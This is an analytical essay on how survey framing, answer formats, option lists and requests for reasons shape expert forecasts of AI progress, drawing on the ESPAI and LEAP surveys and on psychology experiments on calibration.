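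A small sample can give an unbiased estimate of a probability, but a range taken from it is likely to be too narrow. Suppose a forecaster recalls how long four comparable technologies took to arrive, and the four are a random draw from all such technologies. The share of the four that took less than 20 years equals the true share on average, so the forecaster can use it to answer a fixed-years question. For a fixed-probabilities question, the forecaster may treat the slowest of the four times as a nearly certain upper limit, which would be overconfident. If a fifth technology comes from the same source, each of the five is equally likely to be the slowest, so there is a 20 percent chance that the new one takes longer than all four. If the forecaster says it is 90 percent likely to arrive within the slowest time, the true probability is 80 percent.

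Narrow ranges alone would make the 10 percent year too late and the 90 percent year too early, without shifting the middle year. The ESPAI answers fit this prediction for the 90 percent year but contradict it for the 10 percent year, because the fixed-probabilities group put the 10 percent chance of HLMI at 5 years and the fixed-years group put it at 10. The ESPAI also used a version of the format that is less prone to overconfidence. Soll and Klayman found that people were less overconfident when they gave the low and high values separately, and less again when they also gave a middle one. ESPAI respondents give all three.

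### Starting from today and leaving out "never"

An explanation for HLMI has to account for a shift in the 50 percent point itself. Anchoring can do this if people anchor on the present rather than on a number in the question. Someone asked for a number of years may start at zero and count up, while someone asked for a probability may start at zero percent, because the event has not happened yet, and work up from there. If both stop too soon, the dates are too early and the probabilities too low, so the fixed-years forecast is later at every point on the curve.

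People do stop adjusting too soon in simpler tasks. In *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, Epley and Gilovich (2006) studied questions for which people supply their own starting point, such as 1776 for the year George Washington was elected president, and found that people tended not to move far enough from it. Nobody appears to have tested this with forecasts of dates. The idea fits the results for HLMI, FAOL and the retail job, but it was devised here to fit them, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

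The lack of a place for "never" in fixed-probabilities questions may also move the 50 percent point. Someone who doubts the event will ever happen can give a low probability for every year in a fixed-years question, but is expected to name a year in a fixed-probabilities question. Some ESPAI respondents typed "never" or "infinity" into the box anyway, and Grace and colleagues converted these answers to 100 million years. Others may have set their doubts aside and answered as if the event were certain to happen eventually.

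Dreksler and colleagues' survey shows that people do something like this. On a separate question, the median probability that AI systems would never have subjective experience was 10 percent among the researchers and 25 percent among the public. At least half of the public therefore gave a chance of 75 percent or less that it would ever happen, so no year could fit a 90 percent chance, yet the public's median answer for that year was 2075. Dreksler and colleagues warn that the missing option may have made the fixed-probabilities forecasts earlier and less reliable.

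Leaving out the chance of "never" is more likely to be one of several causes of the gap than the only cause. Suppose a person thinks there is a 30 percent chance of HLMI within 20 years, the median in the fixed-years half, but answers the fixed-probabilities question as if HLMI were certain to arrive some day. If the person's chance of "never" is n percent, the 30 percent becomes 30/(100 − n). To reach the 50 percent that the other half gave, n has to be 40. If n is 10, the figure only rises to 33 percent. The ESPAI did not ask about "never", but a typical belief of 40 percent would be surprising, since half of the people asked the fixed-probabilities question gave a year within 50 years for a 90 percent chance.

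Only an experiment that changes one feature at a time could separate these causes. Adding a "never" box for half of the fixed-probabilities respondents would show how much of the gap disappears. Asking some of the fixed-years respondents about 20, 50 and 100 years instead of 10, 20 and 50 would show whether the choice of years affects the answers. The ESPAI's HLMI question does use 40 years where the others use 50, because the organisers kept a mistake from an earlier edition for consistency. But it also asks about a different event, so the effect of the changed year can't be isolated.

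### Which format is more accurate

Grace and colleagues say they do not know which format is more accurate. Experiments on questions with known answers slightly favour giving people a value and asking for the probability. In *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods*, Abbas, Budescu and colleagues (2008) had people build probability distributions both ways. Giving the value led to slightly but consistently more accurate estimates and fewer answers that contradicted each other. It was also a little faster, and most participants preferred it.

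In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, the people who named values were overconfident, since outcomes they had set at 10 percent occurred 24 percent of the time. The people who gave odds were too cautious, and outcomes they rated at 34 percent on average occurred 26 percent of the time. Giving odds led to the smaller error, 8 percentage points compared with 14, but the errors were in opposite directions, which is an argument for using both formats.

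How far these results apply to HLMI is uncertain. They mostly concern the width of the distribution, whereas the ESPAI formats give different answers about where its middle lies. A person can give a range of sensible width for a technology's arrival and still place the whole range twenty years too late. The quantities in the experiments also had definite values at the time, like the weight of the ox at Plymouth, and "never" was not a possible answer.

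### One combined forecast or two separate ones

Without evidence that one format is better, Grace and colleagues give them equal weight. As with two people's guesses, this protects against relying on the worse one, but it only cancels error if the truth lies between the two. If the true wait for HLMI were 25 years, the midpoint of 17 and 34 would miss by half a year. If the true wait were 10 years, it would miss by 15.5. (The published forecast of 24 years is not quite the midpoint because the researchers averaged probabilities, not years.)

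Adamczewski also favours combining, because readers will remember a single headline number whatever the researchers do, and if given several, they can pick the one that suits their preconceptions. He adds that scientists routinely combine measurements that are alike in some ways and different in others.

He also sets out the opposing view that experts may not have a stable opinion to measure if their answers depend so heavily on the format. An average of 2040 and 2057 would then be a product of the survey's design. If AI Impacts had asked three quarters of its respondents about fixed years, the combined date would have been later even though nobody's beliefs had changed. Grace and colleagues count the framing effects as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts, since an apparently unimportant change in a question should not change the answer so much.

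Readers also need separate figures to compare one survey with another. If one organisation asks AI researchers for probabilities by fixed years and another asks for the year when the probability reaches 50 percent, their results could be 17 years apart even if the respondents agreed completely. Readers can't allow for this difference if they see only a combined figure. Publishing the two components beside the combined forecast takes one extra line and addresses most of both sides' concerns, though newspapers could still quote only the combined date.

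Organisers could use resolved questions to test which format deserves more weight. They would assign forecasters at random to a format, ask about many events that might happen within a few years, and fit the same kind of curve to everyone's answers. They would then compute Brier scores at dates between those named in the fixed-years questions. Scoring at the named dates would favour the fixed-years group, because they would have given those probabilities directly, while the other group's would come from a fitted curve.

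Not very many events are needed if the gap is as wide as it was for HLMI. Suppose one format gives each of 25 independent events a 50 percent chance of happening by a certain date and the other gives each 30 percent. On average, 12.5 events would happen if the higher figure is right and 7.5 if the lower one is, and the count would typically vary by about 2.5 through chance. A hundred events would be enough to tell the two apart clearly.

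Finding independent events is the difficult part. The 39 tasks in the ESPAI are not independent enough, because nearly all of them depend on the same progress in AI. The format that gives earlier dates will be more accurate on most of the tasks if that progress is faster than the respondents expected, and less accurate if it is slower. A test would need events from many fields, including some in which things usually take longer than people expect.

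## How the description of the event and the answer options change the forecast

Respondents to the 2023 ESPAI gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people (HLMI) by 2047. They put the same chance for every occupation (FAOL) at 2116. This 69-year gap is odd, because a machine that can do every task should also be able to do every job. The survey's two question formats made a smaller difference, giving HLMI dates 17 years apart.

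### All tasks and all occupations

The gap has appeared in every wave of the survey. The first three rows of the table come from Grace and colleagues and the last from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026):

| Survey | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
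| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap also appears in the raw answers that Adamczewski tabulated, so the method of averaging did not create it. Among people who gave years, the median estimate for reaching an even chance was 20 years for HLMI and 70 years for FAOL. Among people who gave probabilities, the median chance within 20 years was 30 percent for HLMI and 2 percent for FAOL.

The case for calling this a framing effect has four premises:

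1. Every occupation is either a complex task or a collection of tasks.
2. If unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can therefore do every occupation better and more cheaply.
3. FAOL then can't come later than HLMI, so nobody should give FAOL a lower probability than HLMI for any year.
4. The survey assigned the questions at random, so the two groups of respondents should have had similar beliefs.

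If all four are true, the FAOL group's lower probabilities must come from the question and not from a different view of machines. The argument holds even if HLMI and FAOL are different events. FAOL could come first, because some tasks belong to no occupation, but that would make the forecast dates for FAOL earlier, and they are much later.

Answers to another question in the 2023 survey support the earlier date. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it. Extending that rate gave a median of 19 more years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. This is only a rough check, because it assumes a constant rate and covers one area at a time.

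### Why the two questions may differ

Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and say they do not know its cause. In the 2024 preprint of their paper, they describe the relationship between tasks and occupations as debatable, which casts doubt on the first premise. Read literally, "every task" includes a lawyer's work of deciding which task to do next, keeping track of a case for months and noticing when a plan is failing. But someone who pictures a task as a short, well-defined piece of work could expect, without contradiction, that machines will master tasks decades before jobs.

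Apart from the definitions, the questions also differed in that only the HLMI group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so people in the FAOL group who feared a war or a ban on research could have given later dates. But this can explain only a small part of the gap. For disruption alone to reduce the HLMI group's 30 percent chance within 20 years to the FAOL group's 2 percent, a respondent would have to put the chance of a disruption severe enough to prevent FAOL in that time at 93 percent.

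Based on their experience testing the questions, Grace and colleagues suggest that people may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Other answers in the survey make this unlikely to be the main cause. Respondents expected machines to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new house within 17 years, sooner than they expected HLMI. When the FAOL group named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, the most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77.

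Respondents may also have forecast when machines would be adopted instead of when they would be feasible, although the question told them not to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AI forecasts, misread the survey in this way when it described FAOL as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment". If analysts writing about the survey can make this mistake, so can respondents filling in a long questionnaire. Employers often take decades to adopt a technology, so this mistake could account for a large part of the gap, but nobody has measured how many respondents misread the question this way.

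The last difference is the order of the questions. Before dating FAOL, respondents dated the automation of four listed occupations, including surgeon and AI researcher, and then of one they thought would be among the last to be automated. They had therefore just thought about one of the hardest cases, and to be consistent, they could not date FAOL earlier than that occupation. The HLMI group did no such exercise.

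### Describing an event in parts

Psychologists have found that thinking about the parts of an event changes its judged probability. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. On this theory, each description has a degree of support, s, which is the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of A instead of B is

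P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

A more detailed description of the same event usually has more support, because it reminds people of possibilities they would otherwise overlook.

In one experiment, students estimated the chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a particular cause. Their average estimate for natural causes was 58 percent. When the question split natural causes into heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the three estimates added up to 73 percent. The total estimate for unnatural causes rose from 32 percent to 53 percent when the question listed accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes separately. The true figures were about 92 percent for natural causes and 8 percent for unnatural ones, so splitting the category made the estimate more accurate for natural causes and less accurate for unnatural ones.

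FAOL requires many things to happen, so listing occupations has the opposite effect on its judged probability. FAOL fails to arrive by 2050 if machines still can't replace workers in even one occupation, such as surgery or AI research. Naming these occupations adds support for failure. If success and failure start with equal support, the judged probability of success is 50 percent. If the list doubles the support for failure, that probability falls to 1/(1 + 2), or 33 percent.

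The direction of the effect fits the survey, but the size of the gap is harder to explain. The median chance of no HLMI within 20 years was 70 percent, and the median chance of no FAOL was 98 percent, 1.4 times as high. In the experiment on causes of death, splitting a category multiplied its probability by 1.26 and 1.66, but those figures come from adding up separate estimates. The effect is usually smaller when people give one estimate for an event described in detail, and the FAOL group gave one estimate for all occupations together. Thinking in parts therefore probably explains some of the gap, and the adoption mistake or a different idea of "task" probably explains much of the rest.

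If this is right, the earlier date may be the distorted one, because people who don't think about the hardest tasks may date HLMI too early. Suppose five difficult tasks each have an even chance of being feasible by 2050. If their dates were independent, the chance of all five being feasible by then would be 1 in 32, or about 3 percent. Progress on one task usually helps with others, so the real figure would be much higher, but it would still be below 50 percent unless the five always succeeded or failed together. In the 2023 survey, respondents dated the slowest of the 39 separate tasks, solving a long-standing mathematical problem, 27 years ahead, but they dated HLMI, which covers every task, 24 years ahead.

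AI Impacts could test this explanation by asking half of the HLMI group first to name and date the last task that machines would master, and then to date HLMI. If their HLMI dates moved most of the way towards the FAOL dates, the order of the questions would be the main cause.

### The date that other writers quote

Grace and colleagues report both dates in their abstract, but other writers mostly repeat only the earlier one, for HLMI. Adamczewski looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2024 preprint. Of the seven that gave either date, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. The sample is small and not random, but such a lopsided result would be unlikely if writers were picking between the dates at random.

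Adamczewski therefore recommends one headline forecast that combines both questions. More people had answered the HLMI question, so he resampled the FAOL answers to give the two groups equal weight. With his other changes to the method, this gave a 50% chance by 2073. He notes that Grace and colleagues already combine the two question formats, which also produce very different dates, and argues that anyone who objects to merging HLMI with FAOL should object to that too. He has "moderate" confidence that merging is an improvement.

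The two cases are not quite alike, however, because both formats concern the same event by construction, whereas HLMI and FAOL are defined differently and it is disputed whether they amount to the same event. If many in the FAOL group were thinking of adoption, 2073 mixes a date for when machines could do the work with a date for when they will be doing it, and is not an estimate of either. The combined date also depends on the choice to weight the two groups equally. Weighting them by their original sizes, 1,714 for HLMI and 774 for FAOL, would have moved it closer to the HLMI date.

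Merging the two dates corrects the bias in what gets quoted, which printing both in the abstract failed to do. But the two dates with their definitions are more useful than the merged date, 2073, to a reader who wants to know what machines will be able to do or what will happen to jobs.

### Dividing the future into options

Many surveys give people a list of outcomes and ask how likely each one is, and the list itself affects the answers. People's probabilities are pulled towards equal shares for each listed outcome. Fox and Clemen call this partition dependence, because the probabilities depend on how the question divides up the possibilities. They suggest that people start by giving every outcome the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know.

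Leaving options off a list can change people's estimates a lot. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) asked people to estimate what percentage of cars' failures to start came from each category of problem on a list. One group saw six named categories, such as a flat battery or a faulty ignition system, and gave about 8 percent to a seventh, "everything else". Another group saw the list without three of the named categories. Those problems now belonged under "everything else", which should have risen to about 47 percent based on the first group's estimates, but the second group gave it only 14 percent. Experienced mechanics also failed to notice how much was missing.

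The original explanation was that people forget causes that aren't on the list. Fox and Clemen argue that forgetting can't fully explain the bias and that the number of categories also matters. An equal share is 14 percent with seven categories and 25 percent with four, so someone who starts from equal shares will give the last category too little when it absorbs the three missing problems. They found that the bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis were susceptible to it.

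Averaging more people's answers does not remove such a bias, because everyone sees the same list.

### LEAP's three scenarios for 2030

In the first LEAP survey, in the summer of 2025, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by the end of 2030. The descriptions covered what AI systems could do reliably and at no more than the cost of a human professional, whether or not anyone used them. The panelists then forecast what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each description as "best matching" the general level of progress. The average expert answered 23 percent for rapid and 28 percent for slow, which leaves 49 percent for moderate.

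In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), Yarrow Bouchard objects that even the survey's slow scenario involves a lot of progress. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. It can also write a three-minute song as good as a major label's and plan and book a family's holiday, while robots in some homes unload the dishwasher. Bouchard considers this close to AGI, and the survey had no option for stalled or modest progress.

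Connacher Murphy, one of the authors of the LEAP report, replied in the discussion below Bouchard's post, speaking for himself and not for the institute. He made several points:

- Someone who expects less than the slow scenario can still choose it, because it would be the best match of the three.
- The question was not meant to cover the extremes, and other LEAP questions allow for very low progress.
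- More scenarios would make the survey longer, and tired respondents give worse answers.
- People disagree about what AI can already do, and some thought that the slow scenario had already happened.

The first reply shows that every outcome has an option, but it doesn't remove the bias. In the experiment with the car, "everything else" also covered every unlisted problem, and people still gave it too low a probability. A panelist who reads about robots and songs may not think of stagnation.

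Adding a fourth option, for stagnation, can make a forecast look more pessimistic even if the panelist's beliefs stay the same. Suppose a panelist's answers are a weighted average of an equal split among the options (30 percent) and real belief (70 percent), and the panelist believes there is a 25 percent chance of progress at or below the slow scenario. With three options, the panelist gives the slow scenario 0.3 × 33.3 + 0.7 × 25, or 27.5 percent. With stagnation added, the panelist gives the two lowest options a total of 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 25, or 32.5 percent. Adding the option would therefore not have made the question neutral, because even a panelist who thought stagnation impossible would have given it 7.5 percent.

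Benjamin Tereick, who disclosed that he had recommended a major grant to the institute, doubted that the framing had much effect. He argued that if the panelists had thought the slow scenario was demanding, they would have given it far more than 28 percent. Bouchard answered that results from a single version of the question can't show whether the framing had much effect. If 95 percent had chosen the slow scenario, someone could just as well have said that the panelists had not been swayed by the framing. Tereick later agreed that the question could have had an option for progress below all three scenarios.

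Bouchard is right that only a second version of the question could measure the effect. If AI Impacts had asked only about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), nobody would have known that asking about occupations would add 69 years to the forecast. Tereick also suggested checking whether the answers fit those to LEAP questions that allow very low progress. That would be weaker evidence but wouldn't need a new survey, though Bouchard found the questions hard to compare directly.

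The units of the answer can matter even more than the list of options. Bouchard cites a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute about the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5 percent when people answered as a percentage, but 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times smaller, when they answered as "1 in X" and saw examples of rare events, such as being struck by lightning. Murphy regards this as a problem with measuring very small probabilities, separate from the effect of a question's phrasing. It is a reason to trust the lowest values in a date distribution, such as the chance that an event happens within a year or two, less than the middle.

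### Shares of votes reported as probabilities

The LEAP report originally presented the 23 percent as the average expert's probability of rapid progress. Bouchard objected that the figure was about whether the rapid scenario would be the best match of three, which is a weaker claim than that it would come true. Bouchard also objected that the figure was a forecast of the share of people who would choose that scenario, not a probability. For example, a candidate who will probably get 55 percent of the vote may have a 90 percent chance of winning.

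Bouchard illustrates the problem with a hypothetical survey question: what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that Eyjafjallajökull, a volcano in Iceland, has erupted again? The true answer will be close to 0 or 100 percent. Two people with almost the same beliefs could reasonably answer 0 and 100 if one thinks an eruption slightly less likely than not and the other thinks it slightly more likely.

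A forecaster could instead give the average of the possible shares, which is the best answer if the score depends on the squared error. Let p be the probability of rapid progress, a the share of panelists who would choose the rapid scenario if progress were rapid, and b the share who would choose it if progress were not. The answer is then

pa + (1 − p)b

This is certain to equal p, whatever p is, only if a is 100 percent and b is zero, so that the panel is unanimous and right. Otherwise the two match only when the panel's errors in each direction happen to cancel, and an answer of 23 percent can come from very different beliefs:

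| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing "rapid" if it is not | Probability of rapid progress behind an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 80% | 10% | about 19% |
| 70% | 20% | 6% |

The survey did not ask for a and b, so nobody can calculate the probabilities from the answers. It is also unclear how many panelists answered the question as written. One admitted in the discussion that they had misread it as asking for a probability.

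Murphy immediately accepted the first objection and promised to add the words "best matching" to the results. He defended presenting the figures as probabilities, arguing that when forecasters predict what a group will later say, their forecasts can be scored, and accurate ones rewarded, even on matters that have no objective test. In December 2025, after further criticism, the institute changed the report to say that the average expert expects 23 percent of LEAP panelists to say that the state of AI most closely matches the rapid scenario.

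This corrects the description of the result, but it can't recover the probability that most readers wanted. With a small change to the question, the institute could have asked for the probability that more panelists would choose "rapid" than any other scenario. Those forecasts could still be scored, because the panel's vote in 2030 would give a yes-or-no answer.

### Dates that depend on a condition

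LEAP's 2026 question about AGI has this better form. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that more than half of the panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, if they do agree, the median forecast for the year is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065.

The median of 2050 does not account for the 20 percent chance that the panel does not reach agreement this century. To include it, we can treat the four median answers as if one person gave them all. That person's overall probability of agreement by a given year is 80 percent of the conditional probability, so for 2050 it is 0.8 × 50, or 40 percent. It reaches 50 percent when the conditional probability is 50/80, or 62.5 percent. This is halfway between the 50 percent at 2050 and the 75 percent at 2065, so if the probability rises linearly between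 those years, the unconditional median is about 2057.

| Probability | Year, assuming it happens before 2100 | Year without that assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2039 | about 2042 |
| 50% | 2050 | about 2057 |
| 75% | 2065 | between 2065 and 2100 |

The condition makes little difference to the early years and much more to the late ones. The last row requires a conditional probability of 93.75 percent, and the published figures don't show when the probability reaches that level.

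A lower chance of the event would have moved the median much further. If the person had given 60 percent instead of 80, the conditional probability would have to reach 83 percent for the overall chance to reach 50 percent, which happens only after 2065. If the person had given less than 50 percent, the event would not have an even chance of happening by any year before 2100, though the published median could still be 2050.

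Treating the medians as one person's answers gives only an approximation, because the experts who doubt that AGI will come this century may not be the ones who gave the latest years. The true median could therefore differ from 2057. The institute could calculate it exactly by combining each expert's two answers before taking the median. An expert who gave less than a 50 percent chance would count as "after 2100", since the calculation doesn't need an exact year for those experts.

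The HLMI date also depends on respondents' assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Suppose someone agrees with the combined 2023 forecast but sees a 10 percent chance of a disruption that prevents HLMI altogether. For that person, the chance of HLMI reaches 50 percent only when the original curve reaches 50/90, or about 56 percent. Adamczewski's figures for that curve are 50 percent in 2047 and 80 percent in 2110. A straight line between them reaches 56 percent in about 2059, though the real curve probably gets there sooner because it rises fastest at the start. The date shifts so much because the curve is nearly flat, rising only about one percentage point every two years on that line.

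## What giving reasons does to a forecaster's own estimate

Many organisers of crowd forecasts ask people for reasons as well as numbers. They may expect that writing reasons will improve the forecast, or that the reasons will show which forecasters to trust. The request may also change who answers, because people who dislike writing can skip the question or abandon the survey. Each effect needs its own evidence. For example, organisers could identify a good forecaster from the reasons given, even if writing them did not make that person more accurate.

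### Reasons for and against an answer

The best-known experiments on writing reasons used quiz questions, on which people tend to be overconfident. In earlier research, people who said they were certain of an answer were wrong about 20 percent of the time. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, suspected that people look for evidence that supports the answer they favour and neglect other evidence.

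They gave 73 volunteers questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. The volunteers chose an answer and gave a probability between 50 and 100 percent that it was right. For a further ten questions, they first listed every reason they could think of for and against each answer, and rated how strong each reason was. This took about three minutes per question. Koriat and colleagues left out five people who skipped probabilities or misused the scale. The other 68 did better after listing reasons:

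| | Without reasons | After listing reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 62.9% | 66.9% |
| Average stated probability | 72.0% | 69.7% |
| Overconfidence (the difference) | 9.1 points | 2.8 points |
| Brier score | 0.246 | 0.209 |

Always answering 50 percent scores 0.25, so the volunteers hardly beat guessing when they gave no reasons. With reasons, overconfidence fell by 6.3 points, of which 4.0 came from more correct answers and 2.3 from lower probabilities. The rise in correct answers could have been due to chance, but the drop in overconfidence was statistically significant. That drop was about as large as the improvement from a training programme in which people learned after each session of 200 questions how well calibrated they had been.

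Practice or extra effort might have explained the improvement, since everyone had first answered the questions without reasons, and listing reasons made people work harder. Koriat and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 200 new volunteers, who answered 30 questions in the ordinary way and 30 more with written reasons. When giving reasons, the volunteers this time chose an answer first, then wrote one reason supporting it, one contradicting it, or one of each, and finally gave the probability that it was right. Calibration error here is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the share of answers that were right.

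| Reason written | Overconfidence, without and with the reason | Calibration error, without and with the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting the answer | 9.8 and 9.4 points | 0.020 and 0.018 |
| Contradicting the answer | 7.4 and 5.2 points | 0.015 and 0.009 |
| One of each | 6.7 and 5.7 points | 0.012 and 0.006 |

The fall in calibration error was statistically significant only among people who wrote a contradicting reason. Koriat and colleagues infer that people already think of supporting reasons without being asked. Effort alone can't explain the result, because writing a supporting reason also took effort but changed almost nothing. Practice can't explain it either, since calibration did not improve from one set of ordinary questions to the next.

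Contradicting reasons were hard to produce. Of the 66 people Koriat and colleagues asked for them, 11 wrote only or mostly supporting reasons. The analysis in the table excludes these 11 people, but the result remained significant when they were included.

Calibration error fell by 0.006 both in the group that wrote only a contradicting reason and in the group that wrote one reason of each kind. Only the first fall was statistically significant, which is weak evidence that the instructions differed in effect, though the paper treats the second group's lack of improvement as a puzzle. Still, Koriat and colleagues found no improvement among another 44 people who wrote a reason for each answer before choosing. They also noticed that when people gave a reason on each side, the contradicting one was often just a qualification of the supporting one. A single token objection may do little, whereas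 a full list of reasons on both sides had a clear benefit.

Even people who had listed reasons on both sides relied mainly on the evidence for their own answer. Their stated probability had a correlation of 0.66 with the strength of their first reason for the answer they chose, and zero with the strength of their first reason for the answer they rejected. Listing objections seems to have lowered people's confidence in general, but not by more when the objections were stronger.

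Other researchers have adopted the same explanation of overconfidence. *Known Unknowns* (2015) suggests that it partly explains why people believed before the Iraq war that Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction, since observers may have given too much weight to evidence that fitted the claim.

### Reasons against an event and reasons against a forecast

In a 1985 study, Stephen Hoch asked business students to predict months ahead how their job searches would turn out, and found that they tended to be too optimistic. Students who first wrote down why their search might not go as they hoped made more accurate predictions, while writing down why it might go well made no difference.

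Giving reasons does not always help. When lawyers predicting the results of their own cases wrote down why they might miss their goals, their calibration did not improve.

Hoch's result may also depend on the direction of the students' error. Thinking about obstacles makes an event seem less likely, which improves an estimate that was too high but worsens one that was too low. The XPT's superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3 percent chance of a gold-level result at the mathematical olympiad, and they would probably have gone even lower if the organisers had asked why it might not happen. Koriat and colleagues' instruction avoids this problem because people must give reasons against their own answer, which for a forecast of 2.3 percent means reasons why the event might happen.

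Someone who answers "2045" could be wrong in either direction, so they need to consider why the event might come sooner or later. Writing down both kinds of reason should widen their date distribution without necessarily moving its middle. This would often be an improvement, since people usually give ranges that are too narrow. An organiser who asked only what might delay the event would encourage later dates.

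### Explaining only one outcome

Some experiments have found that giving reasons makes judgments worse. In 1977, Lee Ross and colleagues had people read a psychiatric patient's case history and explain how a particular event later in the patient's life might have happened. These people then rated the event as more likely than people who hadn't explained it, even if they knew from the start that it was hypothetical.

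In 1991, Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler reported an experiment with strawberry jams. Students who analysed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with expert tasters than students who only tasted and rated them. Wilson and Schooler argued that people settle on reasons that are easy to put into words, even if those reasons have little to do with their original reaction, and then change their judgment to fit.

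These findings are compatible with those of Koriat and colleagues because the tasks were different. Ross's readers had to explain only the outcome that the researchers chose. The quiz-takers who wrote only a supporting reason also argued one side, but they had already picked that side, so writing the reason probably added nothing new. The jam tasters were reporting a preference, for which a first impression may be a better guide than an argument. Forecasters often have useful evidence that is easy to state, such as how often similar events have happened.

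The most important factor is therefore whether people have to look for reasons against their own forecast. A box labelled "Please explain your forecast" mainly prompts them to defend the number they have already entered, and Koriat and colleagues' results suggest that this would hardly affect accuracy. An organiser who wants better forecasts has more reason to ask people what could make their forecast too early or too late, and then let them revise it.

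### Assuming that the first guess is wrong

In an experiment published in 2009, Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig tested whether averaging a person's two guesses works better when the person thinks of reasons against the first guess before making the second. People estimated the years in which historical events had happened. Some then had to assume that their first guess was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether those reasons meant it was too early or too late, and guess again. Averaging the two guesses improved accuracy more for these people than for those who simply guessed twice. The gain was only about half as large as the gain from averaging with another person's guess.

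Chris White and John Antonakis disputed this comparison in 2013. People who simply guessed again often repeated their first answer, and averaging two identical guesses changes nothing. When White and Antonakis reanalysed the data with measures that did not depend on how often people repeated themselves, the two groups improved equally. The instructions may help by preventing repeated answers, but if that is their only advantage, asking for a different second guess might work just as well as asking for reasons.

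The instructions suit questions about dates because they let the forecaster decide whether the first guess was too early or too late. But past dates are an easier test than future ones, because people may remember facts that set both an earliest and a latest possible date.

### Judging forecasters on their reasons or on their results

Forecasters may think differently if they know that somebody will judge their reasoning. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, tested this in the fourth season of the IARPA geopolitical tournament, which lasted almost ten months from August 2014. They trained 1,850 people and randomly assigned them to one of three forms of accountability:

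- Under outcome accountability, only the accuracy of the forecasts counted.
- Under process accountability, only the quality of the reasoning and research counted.
- Under hybrid accountability, both counted equally.

About two thirds of the people worked in teams and the others worked alone. One question, for example, was whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015. Everyone could write a justification for their forecast and update the forecast until the question closed.

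Chang and colleagues scored process out of 100. Half the points depended on habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier seasons, such as updating forecasts often, linking to sources and clicking on news stories. The other half came from ratings by trained forecasters outside the experiment, who judged how useful each justification was and how well it applied guidelines from the training. One guideline was to find out how often similar events had happened. On average, about 11 people rated each justification.

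The table shows the Brier score of each group's average forecast and how often people outside the experiment changed their own forecasts after reading a justification. These Brier scores run from 0 to 2, so a forecast of 50 percent on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

| Basis of judgment | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Readings that led to a changed forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 | 8.2% |
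| Hybrid | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |

Judging people on their process rather than their results made the crowd forecast less accurate, raising its Brier score by 19 percent. Among individuals, the difference was small and only just statistically significant, and it appeared only on questions from later in the season. Chang and colleagues suggest that people judged on results were freer to try new strategies and keep those that worked. Part of the difference may also come from feedback. People judged on results received an accuracy score each time one of their questions closed, about three times a month, while people judged on process learned the outcomes but got no detailed breakdown of their accuracy until the end of the season.

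The people judged on process wrote more persuasive justifications, so they helped readers more often. When readers changed their forecasts, they became more accurate 85 percent of the time, and the average improvement was about the same whichever group had written the justification. People under hybrid accountability kept most of this advantage in persuasiveness, and their own forecasts were about as accurate as those of people judged only on results.

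Chang and colleagues also looked at forecasters who were not accountable for anything. On a separate website, their average forecast had a Brier score of 0.411, compared with 0.282 for people there who were judged on results. This difference is much larger, but they warn that the unaccountable group was not randomly assigned. It also received no feedback or training. The lack of training probably mattered little, because in the main experiment untrained people judged on results were as accurate as trained ones.

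None of these comparisons isolates the effect of writing reasons, because people in all three main groups could write them. They do show that grading reasons is a poor substitute for scoring forecasts, at least when forecasters get results within months. For an event decades away, nobody can score the forecasts in time, so an organiser may have only the reasons to judge.

### What rationales reveal about accuracy

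*Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong, Ritter and Hovy, 2020) examined whether good forecasters write differently, using comments on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website. It compared the 500 most accurate and the 500 least accurate of 2,284 people who had written enough to analyse.

The accurate forecasters wrote longer comments, averaging 69 words and punctuation marks compared with 47. They also used more numbers, quoted outside sources more often, expressed more uncertainty and referred more to the past. Their language was less emotional and harder to read. Given only the comments, a computer program could identify which of the two groups a person was in about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When Zong and colleagues compared the best and worst 1,000, which included nearly everyone, the program's accuracy fell to about 65 percent.

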